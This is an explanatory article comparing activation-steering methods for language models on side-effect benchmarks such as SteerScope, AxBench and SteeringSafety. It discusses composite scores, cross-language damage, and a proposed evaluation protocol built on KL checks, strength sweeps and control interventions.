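Each study so far used its own models, tests and steering strengths, so their figures can't show which kind of edit has the fewest side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts 23 methods through the same tests in SteerScope, a benchmark released in October 2026. Nineteen of the methods change activations, including some that steer with one learned feature or a few single coordinates. The other four are baselines: two kinds of prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights.

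The benchmark uses the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, from 2024. The steering targets are 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, most methods learn from 72 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair expressing the concept and the other avoiding it.

### How SteerScope scores a side effect

Yang and colleagues measure the intended effect by giving the steered model ordinary instructions and having another language model rate from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expresses the concept. Eleven of the 15 metrics measure side effects. Two of these are also ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. The other nine test general knowledge, language understanding, simple mathematics, precise instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, and how often the model answers harmful requests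 or refuses harmless ones. The remaining three metrics cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training examples.

Each side effect is a difference from the unsteered model on the same questions. If $x_j(\alpha)$ is the average score on metric $j$ at steering strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is the metric's range, the degradation is

$$d_j = \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven values. Suppose steering lowers relevance by 0.4 points out of 2 and accuracy on the knowledge test from 60% to 55%, and changes nothing else. The two degradations are 0.2 and 0.05, and the composite is 0.25/11, or about 0.023.

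Averaging signed values lets improvements offset harms. If steering makes a model 10 points less biased and 10 points less truthful, the composite is zero. The composite therefore measures net damage rather than side effects in the broader sense of any unintended change. None of the 15 metrics compares output distributions directly.

For most activation methods, Yang and colleagues ran the tests at 14 strengths and plotted the composite against the intended effect. Testing at a single strength can mislead, because a weak setting makes a method look harmless and a strong one makes it look effective. Readers can use the curves to compare the damage two methods do when they express the concept equally well.

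### No activation method improved on prompting

In both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more clearly than the main prompting baseline also had a larger composite side effect. This baseline puts a short instruction for the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request.

The closest rival was A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of such a prompt by changing activations at every layer, with a strength that varies by token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, but its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12. A test limited to concept, relevance and fluency would have ranked A-PSR above prompting. On 50 text concepts in the larger model, it improved the combined score for those three ratings by 1.18 points, compared with 1.03 for prompting, and its relevance and fluency fell by only 10% and 5%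 of their ranges. If those losses are typical of all 500 concepts, the other nine metrics must have fallen by about 13% on average.

The result doesn't depend much on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no other method beat prompting on both in more than 99.8% of the draws for each model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore find an activation method that does better than prompting.

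This result is weaker than it may sound because A-PSR expresses concepts more clearly than the prompt does. A-PSR remains a reasonable choice for someone who needs a strong effect and can accept the damage. Prompting also has only one setting here, whereas a user can adjust the strength of an activation edit.

Prompting's advantage likely comes from the model interpreting the instruction in context. A multiple-choice answer has no room to mention the concept, so the instruction may have little effect on which letter the model chooses. By contrast, a constant intervention on internal units affects every token, whether or not the concept fits.

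### Single features and single coordinates

The table shows the sparse methods' results on English instructions for the 50 text concepts. Each entry gives the changes in points on the 0–2 scales, as concept gained / relevance lost / fluency lost. Each method runs at the strength that gave it the best combined score. DiffMean changes the whole residual stream vector by adding the difference between the average activations on responses with and without the concept. The SAE method uses the feature whose label matches the concept, and SAE-A uses the feature that best separates the two sets of responses. AUSteer scales ten individual coordinates. The random control applies DiffMean after shuffling the labels of the responses.

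| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 0.11 / 0.01 | 1.08 / 0.04 / 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 0.48 / 0.07 | 1.41 / 0.20 / 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.38 / 0.14 |
| SAE | 0.16 / 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.23 |
| SAE-A | 0.11 / 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.25 / 0.15 |
| AUSteer | −0.01 / 0.00 / 0.02 | −0.01 / −0.01 / 0.02 |
| Random control | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.03 |

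Steering with one learned feature, the SAE method, had larger side effects than changing the whole vector with DiffMean. In the larger model, the SAE method lost 1.5 points of relevance for each point of concept expression gained, compared with 0.8 for DiffMean, 0.14 for A-PSR and 0.04 for prompting.

Poor labels may explain part of this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that an earlier benchmark underrated SAE features because it relied on automatically generated descriptions of them. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept only features likely to affect the output, and chose a steering strength for each one. These features came close to LoRA on that benchmark but did worse than prompting. However, their method keeps only the 50 best feature-tag matches, so the result describes the most steerable features and is weak evidence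 about steering a concept chosen in advance.

AUSteer had almost no side effects in SteerScope because it had almost no effect at all. This is surprising, because Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, introduced it with strong results under the slogan "steering less achieves more". They compare each coordinate's activation on a good answer and a bad answer to the same question, over up to 1,000 pairs. A coordinate scores highly if the difference nearly always has the same sign. If $r$ is the share of pairs with the more common sign, AUSteer replaces the activation $x$ with

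$$\hat{x} = (1 \pm \alpha r)\,x$$

using the plus sign for coordinates that are higher on good answers and the minus sign for the rest.

The feed-forward version raised Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy on five reasoning and maths tests from 78.2% to 84.0% by changing at most 100 coordinates. Methods that changed far more coordinates reached about 82% at best. Changing randomly chosen coordinates gave 79.1%, so most of the gain came from how the coordinates were chosen. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, changing fewer than 100 coordinates raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%. Accuracy was 73.2% with 500 coordinates, and with 1,000 there was no gain.

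These edits change few coordinates but can change each one greatly. The best strengths ranged from 8 to 100. With $\alpha = 50$ and $r = 0.8$, a favoured coordinate is multiplied by 41 and a disfavoured one by −39. The scaling preserves the sign of a disfavoured coordinate only while $\alpha r$ is below 1, although Feng and colleagues describe it as preserving an activation's sign. They did not test the edits on text unrelated to the task.

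The difference between the tasks may explain why AUSteer failed in SteerScope. Multiplying an activation strengthens an existing signal, which can help a model choose between "yes" and "no". When the user asks for a recipe and the target concept is baseball, there may be no baseball signal to multiply. SteerScope also fixed the number of coordinates at ten, whereas Feng and colleagues tuned it for each task.

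The random control shows that a mild push in an arbitrary direction is nearly harmless. It can't show how much damage comes from disturbance alone, because the selection rule picks the strength with the best combined score, and for a useless direction that strength tends to change little.

In another SteerScope experiment, some weak pushes slightly improved the smaller model's accuracy on the knowledge test. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of these pushes, the gains disappeared or became losses, so the gains depended on direction and didn't come just from slightly disturbing the model.

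### Larger side effects in other languages

The methods learned each concept from English responses. Yang and colleagues then gave the steered models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and compared the answers with those of the unsteered model in each language. The intended effect mostly carried over, but the side effects grew. In the smaller model, 13 methods had a large enough effect in English to compare. Of these, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and nine reduced fluency more.

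DiffMean's concept gain in the smaller model was 0.31 in both conditions, but its loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 and its loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61. The SAE method's losses also roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28 for fluency and from 0.15 to 0.31 for relevance. Prompting's loss of relevance rose from 0.11 to 0.20, but its fluency hardly changed. The pattern was similar in the larger model, although A-PSR lost less fluency in other languages than in English.

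A developer who tested one of these edits only in English would therefore usually underestimate the damage for users of other languages, even after confirming that the edit still worked in those languages.

### What earlier tests measured and missed

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful by shifting the outputs of 48 attention heads. They shifted each head's output along the direction from its average on false answers to its average on true ones. To measure side effects, they used ordinary web text and computed the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without the shift, along with the cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the text).

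The table compares several versions. The first score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model can't do well by declining to answer.

| Edit | Strength | Truthful × informative (%) | Cross-entropy | KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 2.16 | 0 |
| 48 heads, random direction | 20 | 31.2 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| 48 heads, truthful direction | 20 | 42.3 | 2.41 | 0.27 |
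| All heads, truthful direction | 5 | 35.4 | 2.19 | 0.08 |
| As many coordinates as in 48 heads, chosen singly | 15 | 39.2 | 4.01 | 1.95 |

Editing individually chosen coordinates disturbed the model's output on web text seven times as much as editing whole chosen heads, although both edits changed the same number of coordinates and the first used a lower strength. Of the three edits for truthfulness, a weak edit to every head disturbed the output least but also helped least. Choosing single coordinates is therefore not always more precise, though the AUSteer results might suggest it is. The two studies chose their coordinates differently, and only a KL measurement on AUSteer could show whether its choices have smaller side effects.

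The edit also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%. MMLU alone would have shown only an improvement, but the divergence shows that the model's predictions on web text changed considerably. Because the divergence is an average over web text, it can't show which predictions changed or whether the changes matter.

Later benchmarks evaluated the model's own answers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency that SteerScope reuses. It combines the three with a harmonic mean, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. The combined score falls when an edit makes the model ignore the user or write gibberish, but it doesn't measure loss of knowledge or changes in bias.

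The ratings are also noisy. In a check of the AxBench judge on texts from steered models, its scores correlated at 0.58 with people's scores, about the same as the 0.57 correlation between different people's scores. The judge is about as reliable as a human rater, but small differences between methods mean little unless they are based on many answers.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested whether steering one safety-related behaviour changes others. They steered three models with five methods that edit whole directions, then measured every behaviour they had not targeted. Their summary score for $n$ datasets is

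$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}(y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

where $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, so the model that became 10 points less biased and 10 points less truthful would score 10 on those two tests instead of zero. This makes it a better measure of unintended change than SteerScope's composite, though it doesn't show whether the change is for the worse.

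Steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2% on average. It had the largest effects on social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgements, so testing general ability alone would have missed most of the side effects. In the 2026 version of *SteeringSafety*, steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 21% to the right or 19% to the left, depending on the model.

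The same study gives some evidence that a KL check on neutral prompts helps. Siu and colleagues normally reject candidate directions that change the next-token distribution too much on everyday instructions. Without this filter, unintended changes often more than doubled. Part of the increase probably comes from stronger steering, since the intended effects were usually at least as large. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) instead use KL divergence in training. Before steering a model, they train it to give nearly the same outputs on harmless prompts with and without steering.

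An aggregate score can hide how an edit changed even the behaviour it targets. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models away from social stereotypes. The edit suppressed stereotypical answers in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. The aggregate bias score did not show this difference, but reporting the probability of each kind of answer separately would have.

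*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity, its term for the absence of side effects, into three kinds. One of the paper's edits makes a model rely on a supplied document when the document contradicts what the model learned in training.

| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Test for this edit |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Perplexity, general knowledge, maths problems |
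| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | Answering from memory when there is no document |
| Robust | The same related behaviour in unusual conditions | Answering from memory when the document is irrelevant |

The edited models mostly kept general and control specificity but lost much of their robust specificity, because they became more easily misled by irrelevant documents. Goyal and Daumé also found that steering meant only to reduce needless refusals can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity at least in part, and none tested robust specificity.

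### A test protocol

These gaps suggest five parts for a sound test of any edit, whether it changes one neuron or a whole vector.

To measure side effects on neutral text, meaning text that doesn't call for the concept, researchers can run the steered and unsteered models on it and compute the KL divergence between their predictions over the whole vocabulary at every token. The text should include code, dialogue and several languages as well as encyclopaedia articles. Reporting the worst passages along with the average would reveal damage that affects only a few kinds of text. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, recommend measuring perplexity on high-quality text and running small versions of popular benchmarks. These are useful additions, but perplexity can stay the same even when the model favours different tokens.

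Tests should include near-target text, which resembles the target but which steering should not affect. For an edit about birds, this could include text about bats, aeroplanes and the cranes on building sites. AxBench already contains suitable examples, written by a language model using words related to each concept in a different sense. AxBench uses these texts to test whether a method can detect a concept, but they could also show whether steering affects nearby concepts. The irrelevant documents used by Goyal and Daumé serve a similar purpose for behaviours.

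In a free-generation test, the edited model writes long answers to ordinary requests and also writes from an empty prompt. Errors can build up over a long answer in ways that a test on fixed text won't show. Besides fluency and relevance, the checks should cover repeated phrases, answer length, language and variety between samples. Scoring the edited model's texts under both the original and edited models also estimates how far the two diverge over whole texts. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* likewise calls for using the models' probabilities, in contexts similar to the intended use.

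A strength sweep measures the intended effect and the side effects at many strengths, so that edits can be compared at the same level of intended effect. If a method never reaches that level, this should be reported, and its low side effects should not count in its favour. The prompts used to choose a strength should be different from those used to report the result. Yang and colleagues used the same English prompts for both when they picked one strength per method, and they acknowledge that this may make the results at that setting look better than they are.

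**Control interventions.** Each control rules out a different explanation, so a thorough test needs several.

| Control | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Several random directions, with pushes of the same length | How much damage any disturbance of that size causes |
| An unrelated learned feature, with a push of the same length | Whether the damage is specific to the concept |
| Random units of the same type, with the total change matched in length | Whether the choice of units matters |
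| The same direction with its sign reversed | Whether the change depends on which way the edit pushes |
| A prompt with the same intended effect | Whether editing activations has any advantage |

Steering an unrelated feature was the control that changed the interpretation of the refusal experiment in Phi-3 Mini. It is also a stricter test than steering along a random direction, which can understate how much steering disturbs the model. Random controls need repeated draws because a single draw may include a unit that the whole model depends on.
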